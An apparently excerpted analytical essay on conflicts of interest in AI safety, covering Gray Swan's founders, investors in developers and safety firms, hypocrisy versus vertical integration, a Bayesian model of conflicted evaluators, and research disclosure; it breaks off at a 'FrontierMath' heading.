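### Dan Hendrycks, Gray Swan and SB 1047

Dan Hendrycks had a stake in a safety company while he campaigned for a law that might have helped it. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells software to protect them. Hendrycks testified for the bill before a committee of the state legislature on 2 July 2024, and Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July.

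On 19 July, Brandon Gorrell argued on the technology news site Pirate Wires (2024) that Hendrycks's involvement in Gray Swan could be a significant conflict of interest. The bill required outside audits of large models. Gray Swan's first products included Shade, a tool that automatically attacks AI models to find their flaws, and Gorrell reasoned that developers would need tools of this kind to comply. Hendrycks could therefore profit from a market he was helping to create, and his company might gain influence over what counted as safe.

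Hendrycks answered that the bill's auditors would work like an accounting firm, checking whether a developer had done what it promised rather than whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Gorrell replied that the auditors would still need test results, which Shade could supply. Gorrell's reply is persuasive because a company can profit from an audit requirement without being the auditor.

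It is less clear how much Hendrycks influenced the bill. A lawyer for the lobbying arm said the group had given technical advice, while State Senator Scott Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Gorrell thought the group had in effect written the bill. Either way, Hendrycks was one of the bill's best-known advocates, so legislators had good reason to want to know what he owned.

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on SB 1047 and said its business did not depend on the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so how much business it would have brought the company is unknown.

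Gray Swan's later marketing weakens the claim that regulation didn't matter to it. When the company raised $40 million in May 2026, it said in its announcement that tighter regulation around the world was quickly raising the cost of insecure AI. The announcement came two years later and concerned other rules. But security companies commonly make this argument, and it suggests that Hendrycks's shares would have gained value from stricter laws even if Gray Swan never audited anyone.

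The divestment was a sacrifice. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to Hendrycks, says he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity after critics alleged a conflict. A young private company's shares have no market price, so the figure is uncertain. The divestment reduced m in the formula above to zero for the last two months of the campaign, but it could not affect advice Hendrycks had already given on the bill. It would have been better to sell the stake, or at least disclose it prominently, before lobbying began.

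Hendrycks seems to have avoided equity afterwards. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he was advising Elon Musk's AI company xAI for $1 a year and Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, for $12. He had no shares in either. Payments this small remove nearly all the financial interest, although an adviser may still value the access and influence.

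### Zico Kolter's two roles

Another founder of Gray Swan has a more serious, ongoing conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 8 August 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks's divestment. OpenAI (2024) disclosed his work as an adviser to Gray Swan when it announced the appointment. Around that time The Bradford Era (2024) quoted him as saying that bigger systems would need "more and more automated ways to assess their safety". Most experts would agree, but Gray Swan sells automated safety assessments.

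Both of Kolter's roles have grown since then. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation confirmed that he still chaired the committee, which can delay or stop a model's release. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's, though Fortune (2025) reported that he may attend all of the for-profit board's meetings. In May, Link (2026) announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that Kolter is now Gray Swan's chief scientist.

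OpenAI is also a Gray Swan customer. Gray Swan had just over 20 customers in May, so losing a large developer could hurt it badly. Developers including OpenAI had cited its tests in 11 recent safety documents for new models. *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, by Madrona, one of Gray Swan's lead investors, reports that Gray Swan's recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters. In October, Kahn (2026) wrote in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models before release.

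Kolter's two roles create pressures in several directions:

- If the committee asks for more outside testing, OpenAI may buy some of it from Gray Swan.
- If the committee delays a release, it may annoy one of Gray Swan's customers.
- If Gray Swan tested the model, Kolter has to judge the quality of his own company's evidence.
- A delay at OpenAI also helps its rivals, several of which pay Gray Swan too.

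The net effect is hard to judge, and nothing in the public record suggests that money has influenced Kolter's decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, he testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said that nobody had resisted. A chair who wanted only to please a customer would probably have caused fewer delays, though outsiders don't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

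It is not clear whether Kolter steps aside from any decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit reports in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 that directors must disclose potential conflicts and complete a form every year, and that its audit committee oversees the policy. It also reports that it makes no documents public unless the law requires it. Kolter may therefore have a recusal arrangement for Gray Swan that the public cannot see.

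The same return lists no business dealings between the nonprofit and its directors or companies they control. That disclosure does not cover OpenAI's operating companies, which build and test the models. The return also shows that related companies paid Kolter $53,494 for his work as a director that year. Founders normally own shares, and if Kolter's stake in Gray Swan is similar to the one Hendrycks gave up, it is worth far more than the fee.

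Gray Swan treated Hendrycks's stake as a problem because he was promoting a bill that might have raised demand for its products. The case for Kolter to divest is at least as strong, since he oversees safety at one of the company's customers. The argument for tolerating his position is that few people know as much about attacks on AI models, and many who do have companies of their own. But the committee doesn't need him for every decision. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined it in September 2026, and he or another member could decide how much outside testing to request and how far to trust Gray Swan's results.

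### Investors in both businesses

Venture capital funds often own shares both in AI developers and in companies that work on making AI models safer. In April 2025, Menlo Ventures, already a major investor in Anthropic, led a $50 million investment in Goodfire, which makes tools for examining the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire.

By the formula, Menlo seems to have more to gain from reassuring findings than from alarming ones. Anthropic's stock market listing raised more than a thousand times as much as Goodfire's 2025 round, so even a small fall in Anthropic's share price could cost Menlo more than it would gain from a very good year at Goodfire. If Goodfire's tools revealed something alarming inside Anthropic's models, Menlo, as Goodfire's lead investor, and Anthropic, as another shareholder, would both have reason to prefer that the problem be fixed quietly.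 There is no sign that this has happened, and both investors also have an honest reason to back Goodfire, since better tools would make Anthropic's products safer.

Snowflake, a data company that sells AI products to businesses, has a closer commercial link to a safety company. Its investment arm invested in Gray Swan's $40 million round, and Snowflake has built Gray Swan's monitor into its own AI products, where customers can switch it on. So Snowflake gains if customers believe that AI agents are dangerous without a monitor and safe with one, which is the most profitable combination in the table.

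A sale to a developer can reverse a safety company's financial interest in reporting risk. In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a company whose software tests AI applications for security flaws. With the numbers from the first example, each point of reported risk is worth $3 million to the owners of an independent testing company but costs a developer that buys the company $7 million, even if the same engineers keep running the same tests.

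This vertical integration may improve safety if OpenAI uses the software to repair flaws earlier. But Promptfoo's customers also use the software on models made by OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI now has a reason to want tests that its own models pass easily and its rivals' models do not. Promptfoo's main testing tool is open source, so outsiders could spot a crude attempt to bias it. They would find it harder to notice if OpenAI put more effort into testing for problems it had already solved.

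### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The tobacco industry provides the best-known precedent for selling both a danger and its remedy. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which funded research on how to end smoking. Philip Morris was also selling IQOS, a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it, so it stood to gain from research concluding that smokers who can't quit should switch.

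The foundation said it was independent, but the World Health Organization urged governments and public health bodies not to work with it. Philip Morris made a final payment of $122.5 million in 2023, and the foundation later changed its name. Many critics thought the industry's long history of deceiving people about smoking was reason enough to avoid the foundation, without having to show that any particular study was wrong.

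A company that sells AI and also funds research on AI monitors is in a similar position, because it too would profit most from the conclusion that the danger is real but its product can manage it. The two cases differ in what the funder can influence. By 2017 nobody seriously disputed that cigarettes kill, so the foundation's research could mainly affect opinions about the alternatives. The size of the risk from advanced AI is still in dispute, so a funder can influence opinions about both the size of the risk and how well the remedy works.

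A heated-tobacco device replaces cigarettes, so Philip Morris can profit even as cigarettes disappear. An AI monitor, however, is useful only to someone who keeps using AI, so a developer that sells monitors has less reason than Philip Morris to welcome research that recommends giving up its original product.

Refusing the industry's help also restricts AI researchers more than tobacco researchers. A scientist who won't deal with Philip Morris can still buy cigarettes in a shop and study them, but no one can examine an unreleased AI model without dealing with its developer. A complete boycott, like the one many health researchers apply to tobacco companies, would remove the conflict of interest but leave the developers as the only people able to study their most dangerous systems.

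## Hypocrisy and vertical integration compared

Critics often call a company hypocritical when it sells AI and also warns about it or sells protection from it. An economist would be more likely to call the company vertically integrated, which describes what it owns rather than whether it means what it says. The largest AI companies are often called both, so people tend to confuse the two, but each claim needs its own evidence and each problem has its own remedies.

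### What makes someone a hypocrite

Hypocrisy means professing a standard that one does not hold or follow, especially while blaming others for breaking it. Fritz and Miller try to define it precisely in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). They start with two students, Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the law school entrance test. When Jeff blames Kate for cheating, she asks what right he has to blame her.

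Jeff's own cheating isn't enough to make him a hypocrite, because he might blame himself just as much. A past failure to blame oneself isn't enough either. Someone who was once rude to a colleague and excused it, but has since become considerate, can object to rudeness now without hypocrisy. Fritz and Miller conclude that a person is hypocritical about a norm if two things are true:

1. The person is blameworthy for breaking the norm.
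2. The person is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not themselves, and has no good reason for the difference.

On this account, hypocrites lose the right to blame others for breaking that norm. People have this right because they are moral equals, and hypocrites reject that equality by making an exception of themselves. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace also appealed to equality in 2010, arguing that everyone has an interest in avoiding criticism and that hypocrites protect their own interest while disregarding other people's. Fritz and Miller object that this can't explain what is wrong with private hypocritical blame, which may never affect the person blamed. The account is still contested. In *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, Shea lists several rival theories, including ones based on deceit and on a mismatch between judgement and action, and thinks they all face serious objections.

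Kate did cheat, whichever theory is right. An accuser's hypocrisy doesn't affect whether the accusation is true, and Fritz and Miller add that it might still be appropriate for Jeff to accuse her.

Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that condemning a misdeed signals that one doesn't commit it, and that people dislike hypocrites because their signal is false. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the team's five studies. In the first, 619 people read four stories about misdeeds such as doping and cheating on an exam, and thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than denying it did.

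The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Readers thought less of a character who condemned illegal downloading and then did it than of one who denied doing it and then did it. The difference was small, about half the gap between liars and characters who downloaded illegally without comment. A later replication with 338 participants did not confirm it.

The last two studies are more useful for judging companies. Characters who condemned a misdeed but admitted that they sometimes committed it were judged no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing. Admitting to an unrelated misdeed didn't help. If people judge companies the same way, a company that warns of a danger and admits contributing to it should cause much less resentment than one that conceals its part. But the studies used short stories about private individuals and measured what people dislike, which may have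 little to do with whose evidence is reliable.

### What vertical integration is

Vertical integration means that successive stages of supply have the same owner, as when a brewery owns pubs. In AI safety, the stages are the AI product, the research on its risks, and the tools that reduce those risks.

The economist Ronald Coase explained in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies do some things themselves and buy others. Using a market has costs, because somebody has to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract. A firm takes on more work until organising one more task would cost it as much as buying the result from someone else.

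Starting in the 1970s, Oliver Williamson built on Coase's work, arguing that markets work worst when one side must invest in something useful to only one partner and no contract can cover every eventuality. Suppose an evaluator spends two years building tests that work only on one developer's models. Once the tests exist, the developer can insist on a lower fee, because nobody else would pay for them. An evaluator that expects this won't build the tests. The developer can solve this problem by owning the evaluator, but the evaluator then loses its independence.

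Integration has two main benefits for safety. A developer's own researchers can study a model during training and read internal records without negotiating for access, and the company that pays to fix a flaw also pays for some of the damage the flaw would cause. Suppose a flaw would cause $100 million of damage and cost $20 million to fix. A developer that expects to bear 30 per cent of the damage through lawsuits and lost customers saves $10 million by fixing the flaw, but one that expects to bear only 10 per cent loses $10 million by fixing it. This second benefit is therefore greatest for flaws that customers notice and weakest for catastrophes, which mostly hurt people who are not customers and could bankrupt the company before it paid them.

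Economists worry most that an integrated company will shut out its rivals. A developer that sells a monitoring tool could let its own tool read a model's full reasoning and deny competing tools the same access. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors suggested that this could be a large advantage.

Robert Bork and other scholars of the Chicago school doubted that companies usually profit from shutting out rivals. If good monitors make a model more useful, its developer should welcome them from any supplier and charge more for the model. This argument is reasonable for monitors but doesn't apply to evaluators, who can make a model harder to sell by reporting that it is dangerous. Every evaluator needs access to the model, so a developer that controls access may gain by keeping out even an excellent evaluator.

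Four invented organisations show that hypocrisy and integration can occur separately.

| Organisation | Hypocritical? | Integrated? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot company faults rivals for skipping outside tests and skips them itself. Its own staff do all the research on its risks. | Yes | Yes |
| A nonprofit with nothing to sell scolds researchers who hide their funders, and hides its own. | Yes | No |
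| A chatbot company does all its own safety testing, says so plainly and expects no more of its rivals. | No | Yes |
| A publicly funded university group names its funders and asks others to do the same. | No | No |

Readers have as much reason to be wary of the candid chatbot company's safety tests as of the hypocritical company's. But critics are likely to overlook the candid company because it has no hypocrisy to expose.

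### Why policy should attend to ownership

The argument for concentrating on integration has three premises:

1. Policy should target whatever makes evidence unreliable.
2. Incentives make evidence unreliable whether or not the owner is sincere.
3. Exposing an owner's insincerity leaves the incentives in place.

If all three are true, policy should attend to who owns what, and leave hypocrisy to journalists and voters.

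Reliable evidence is a sensible aim for policy on safety research, but governments also want companies to keep promises and tell customers the truth, and hypocrisy may matter a good deal for those aims. The first premise is therefore defensible only if we limit it to policy on evidence.

Holman and Bruner's simulation supports the second premise, because money could not sway its researchers, yet the company's funding still misled them. The drug trials also suggest that sponsorship matters, though they don't show that anyone was insincere. Nobody has measured the effect in AI safety research, so the premise is plausible but unproven there. The premise also supports a wider conclusion than the argument draws, because evaluators who own no stake in a developer can still depend on it for fees and access. A policy that covered only ownership would miss them.

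An owner's sincerity can improve the evidence, because an owner who wants to know the truth may let outside researchers publish whatever they find. But readers can check whether researchers have that freedom without working out why the owner granted it.

The third premise is mostly right. A scandal can drive away a company's customers and staff, and fear of one may keep some companies honest. But if a board replaces a cynical chief executive with a sincere one, the company still makes money from the same products, and an alarming study would hurt it just as much.

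Concentrating on hypocrisy could also make things worse. The more a company promises, the more ways it can fall short, so if regulators and critics punished only hypocrisy, companies would learn to promise less.

### Three objections

The best reason to care about hypocrisy is that broken promises are evidence about future conduct. A government deciding whether to rely on voluntary commitments should look at which ones a company has kept. Whether the company broke a promise matters more here than whether it was sincere, though motives help a little with prediction. A company that dropped a promise because its competitors wouldn't match it might keep the same promise if the law bound all of them, whereas a company that never meant it would probably look for loopholes.

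False public statements can also be unlawful. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over important false statements in the documents for a share sale. Neither kind of case generally requires proof that the company meant to deceive, though some securities fraud claims do. Liability therefore often depends more on whether a statement was false and important than on whether the speaker was a hypocrite. Vague boasts are harder to challenge, because courts tend to treat a phrase like "safety first" as ordinary sales talk.

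Finally, integration may improve safety work, for the reasons that Coase's and Williamson's theories suggest. Outsiders would struggle to build the monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their own agents. A ban on in-house safety research would leave the companies building the same products with fewer people looking for flaws. These are good reasons not to ban integration, but they don't make a company's tests of its own product independent. Companies could keep doing the research while someone they don't pay checks the most important results.

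### How much a conflicted verdict is worth

A conflict of interest makes some verdicts much less informative than others. Suppose a buyer faces 200 products, 100 safe and 100 dangerous. An independent evaluator rates 90 per cent of the safe products and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones as safe. A conflicted evaluator, which belongs to the seller, rates 95 per cent of the safe products and 70 per cent of the dangerous ones as safe.

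Bayes' rule gives the chance that a product is dangerous once we know the verdict. Because the odds start even, we can divide the number of dangerous products that receive that verdict by the total number that receive it.

| | Independent evaluator | Conflicted evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products it calls "safe" | 90 | 95 |
| Dangerous products it calls "safe" | 20 | 70 |
| Chance of danger after "safe" | 20/110 = 18% | 70/165 = 42% |
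| Safe products it calls "dangerous" | 10 | 5 |
| Dangerous products it calls "dangerous" | 80 | 30 |
| Chance of danger after "dangerous" | 80/90 = 89% | 30/35 = 86% |

A "safe" verdict from the independent evaluator lowers the chance that the product is dangerous from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. The same verdict from the conflicted evaluator lowers it only to 42 per cent, so the buyer learns very little. But if the conflicted evaluator says the product is dangerous, the chance rises to 86 per cent, almost as high as if the independent evaluator had said so.

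A warning is convincing if the evaluator rarely raises false alarms. The conflicted evaluator raises only five false alarms for every 100 safe products, because each one would cost its owner money. Lawyers call this kind of admission a statement against interest. Courts sometimes accept such statements as evidence when they would otherwise exclude them as hearsay, on the assumption that people seldom say things that hurt their own interests unless they believe what they are saying.

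The conflicted evaluator causes harm by missing dangerous products. It catches 30 of the 100, while the independent evaluator catches 80. Even if a regulator took every warning from a company seriously, it would learn about fewer than half as many dangerous products as an independent evaluator would find.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the evaluator is sincere. The seller's staff might choose, in good faith, methods that miss most of the dangers and believe every verdict they give, but the chance after a "safe" verdict would still be 42 per cent.

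A warning is much weaker evidence if the evaluator profits from it. Suppose an evaluator that sells monitoring tools says "dangerous" for 95 per cent of the dangerous products and 60 per cent of the safe ones. Its warning raises the chance that a product is dangerous only from 50 per cent to 61 per cent. If it says "safe", the chance falls to 11 per cent, because that verdict goes against its financial interest. To know which verdicts to give more weight, a reader has to work out which result would earn the evaluator's owner more, and that depends on how much the owner has invested in the AI product and in the remedy.

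### Are the companies' warnings a sales pitch?

Leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. These warnings are strong evidence of the danger if they hurt the companies' business, but much weaker evidence if they help it, even if every leader believes them.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that warnings about AI's dangers help the companies that sell it. Cigarette companies resisted regulation by asking for more research into whether their product did harm. Kayser-Bril says AI executives instead talk about enormous future risks, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

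Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was talking about existential risk and praising voluntary rules, and he reports that she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that the executives agreed on this in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

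The timing also fits a simpler explanation. ChatGPT had come out only four months before the call for a pause, and many people with no AI company were alarmed. The final AI Act also imposed extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, an unlikely result of a campaign to escape regulation. Kayser-Bril makes a stronger point when he notes that none of the executives paused. A company risks very little by calling on everyone to stop if it expects nobody to do so, so the letter shouldn't count for much as a statement against interest.

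Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three motives that critics attribute to AI companies: advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from present harms, and trying to get rules that only big companies can meet. He thinks all three accusations are clearly false.

Alexander first replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also names people who left AI companies and then warned about AI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked losing $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

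This is his best point, because readers can take the danger seriously without trusting the companies. Academics who study AI may have their own reasons to think it important, but they usually have much less to gain than a developer's shareholders. The point is weaker as a defence of the companies' motives, because a company can use a true warning to sell something, just as a burglar alarm company can quote accurate crime figures.

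His second reply is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 interview, while he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race between developers. This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to promote Anthropic. But industrial selection works on sincere people too. Investors, customers and staff may have favoured founders who were worried about AI and also wanted to build it over equally worried people who refused to.

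Alexander adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". If talk of extinction reliably sold products, we might expect more of the industry to use it, yet the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly played the risk down. It may still help some companies more than others, since a reputation for caution is worth more to Anthropic, which has built its brand on it, than to a chipmaker.

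Warnings about AI can be separated by who gains from them. "AI could be catastrophic, so you should buy it from the careful company" is an advertisement as well as a warning. A warning in a prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public, is hard to classify. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This might put off some buyers, but companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves if investors later complain that they weren't informed.

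*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage from the filing about "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The passage is some evidence that warning people about AI has a downside for the company, but it doesn't show whether the downside exceeds the benefit.

The most convincing warnings are specific admissions about the speaker's own company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with part of the criticism. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That figure concerns AI in general and might make the technology sound impressive. But he also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have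 a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. That admission seems unlikely to help a company sell shares ten weeks later.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The claim that AI companies want favourable regulation is easier to examine, because anyone can read the laws. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because a ban on legal sales brought them customers. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politics.

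The bootleggers profited from a law the Baptists sincerely supported, but that didn't prove the Baptists wrong about drink. So a self-interested supporter is a reason to ask who gains from each clause of a law, but not enough reason to reject the law. A single company can also be both Baptist and bootlegger, sincerely wanting a rule that happens to hurt its competitors.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", 404 Media reported. Regulatory capture means an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. Sacks thought the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Amodei (2025) answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits".

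When regulation favours large companies, it usually does so through fixed costs. A compulsory audit that costs $5 million is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half the annual revenue of a start-up with $10 million. A law that exempts small developers largely removes this advantage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold counts against the theory that Anthropic supported the law to crush start-ups, though a company might still support a mild law in the hope of avoiding a stricter one.

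The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a harder case for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was the only leading developer that refused to sign a letter urging the US government not to restrict them. Restrictions would help companies that charge for access to their models, as Anthropic does. Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to The State of AI. Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models but signed the letter, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who led the letter, also had an interest, because people who run open models need chips.

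### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, activists and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

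The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, organised the statement. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center "joined" a coalition, but *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says the center led the effort. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's more detailed charges. Anthropic presents self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as a core advantage. In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will slow development or add safeguards, by dropping its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. The center also says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

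The dropped commitment is the most serious charge, because Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on that policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic was still citing the policy as evidence of its care in September, when it defended itself after Coxon's resignation. A government considering Anthropic's voluntary promises should trust them less because of this change, whatever the reason for it.

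The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is less convincing. The change drew public criticism, including from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who called it a "strategic announcement" that showed Anthropic was open for business. Whether the change was quiet matters because, in Jordan's experiments, people forgave those who admitted to falling short. But many customers and employees who had heard of the old promise may never have learned that Anthropic dropped it, and for them the original signal was still false.

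Whether Anthropic is a hypocrite for joining the race depends on what standard it professes. If it holds that nobody should race to build self-improving AI, and faults others for doing so but excuses itself, it is a hypocrite by Fritz and Miller's definition. If it holds that careful developers should stay at the front and push others to improve, it is following its own standard, and critics should argue that the standard is reckless. Anthropic says it holds the second view. Responding to critics in general, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" and to show that a careful company could succeed commercially. City AM quotes Anthropic as claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

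This reply doesn't answer a criticism from Nate Soares, who signed the statement and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argues that a company that does so has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the situation that forces the choice. Anthropic can point out that Amodei has publicly called for companies to coordinate and slow down, but Soares expects much more than an essay. He also accuses Amodei of avoiding the question when a television interviewer asked whether AI could kill all humans.

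Some of the critics have interests of their own. Several of the roughly 90 signers named on the statement's website run or invest in AI businesses. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Joseph Jacks runs OSS Capital, an investment firm. Hendrycks has advised xAI, though for a token fee. Steven Adler, who told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed", co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. That organisation may become more influential if people stop trusting the companies' own standards.

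Most of the named signers are academics, writers and campaigners with no obvious financial stake in Anthropic's failure. They include Wallace, the philosopher of hypocrisy, and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize partly for work on when one firm should own another. The organisers stress that the signers disagree about almost everything else, which makes it less likely that they share a bias. But people with opposite opinions about AI can share an interest in weakening Anthropic, as a business rival and a campaigner for a pause do.

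At least one signer, Geoffrey Irving, may have signed against his own interest. He is chief scientist of Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds, and many of the rich new donors Coefficient could attract work at Anthropic.

Readers can check the main charge without settling any of these questions of motive. They can compare the scaling policy before and after February 2026, and ask who decides whether a new model is safe enough to release. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, makes that decision about models it sells. It would have the same financial interest in the answer even if it had never called itself a safety company.

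## What disclosure does and does not achieve

Disclosure is the cheapest and most common remedy for a conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes it. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place. When Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board, the company announced his work for Gray Swan, and his conflict has grown since.

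Disclosure helps only if it changes what people do. Readers may give a result less weight, contributors may decline to take part, and researchers may avoid ties they would be embarrassed to announce.

### What a useful disclosure contains

The words "supported by industry" tell readers that a conflict exists but not how serious it is. To judge that, they need answers to five questions:

- Who paid for the work, directly or through somebody else?
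- How much did they pay, and how much of the researchers' budget does that cover?
- Which of the researchers hold shares or jobs in companies that the findings could affect?
- Who could see the materials or results early, and who could change or block publication?
- Who supplied the models, data or computing power, and could they withdraw it next time?

It is easy to forget to disclose who could change or block a paper before publication. A company that paid nothing but could delete a paragraph may have had more influence than one that funded all the work but never saw a draft. A statement that nobody had this power is also useful, because without it readers can't tell whether no one had a veto or no one thought to mention it.

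The rules differ greatly between the places where research on AI appears.

| Where the work appears | What authors must declare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Medical journals that use the standard international form | Support for the work, plus payments, shares, patents and travel over three years | Editors mostly take authors' word for it |
| *Science* and *Nature* | Competing interests, financial and otherwise | No mention of travel support |
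| NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | Funding and related financial interests | Reviewers judge anonymous papers without seeing the declaration |
| Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) | No mandatory statement | Readers see only the authors' employers |
| Forums and most preprints | Usually nothing | No editor to ask |

In a comment on O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, the philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out the gap in disclosure rules on travel. He also noted that *Science* asks authors to disclose political, religious or other beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found many undeclared ties in these same families of journals, which suggests that even good rules often fail in practice.

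The last row matters most for AI safety, because much of the field's work appears first, or only, on forums and as preprints. One advantage of a forum over a journal is that anyone can ask an awkward question in public and get an answer the same day.

### A detailed statement from a seller of AI

A September 2026 paper shows how much readers can learn from a good disclosure. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and several of the systems they ranked come from its competitors.

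They answer most of the five questions. Iterate paid for the study, including $245.99 for running the models. No seller of the tested systems gave them credits, discounts or early access. No seller saw the plans or the results before publication, so none could influence the paper or correct a mistake in it. The statement omits the cost of their own time, which was presumably far more than $245.99. It also omits whether they own shares in Iterate and whether the company had to approve the paper.

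The most useful part of the disclosure explains why leaving Iterate's products out of the ranking doesn't work as a safeguard. Iterate first built the test to check its own products before release, so the tasks may reflect the company's idea of what a good system does. Stenstrom and colleagues conclude that the conflict "cannot be mitigated by design".

They also admit that outsiders can't check the scores, because the tasks are secret. As a partial remedy, they publish the procedure and suggest that somebody apply it to a public set of tasks. A reader who distrusts Iterate can ignore the ranking and still use the method. The finding that four of the seven groups of tasks no longer separate the leading systems deserves more trust than the others, because it hurts the company's own test.

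### FrontierMath

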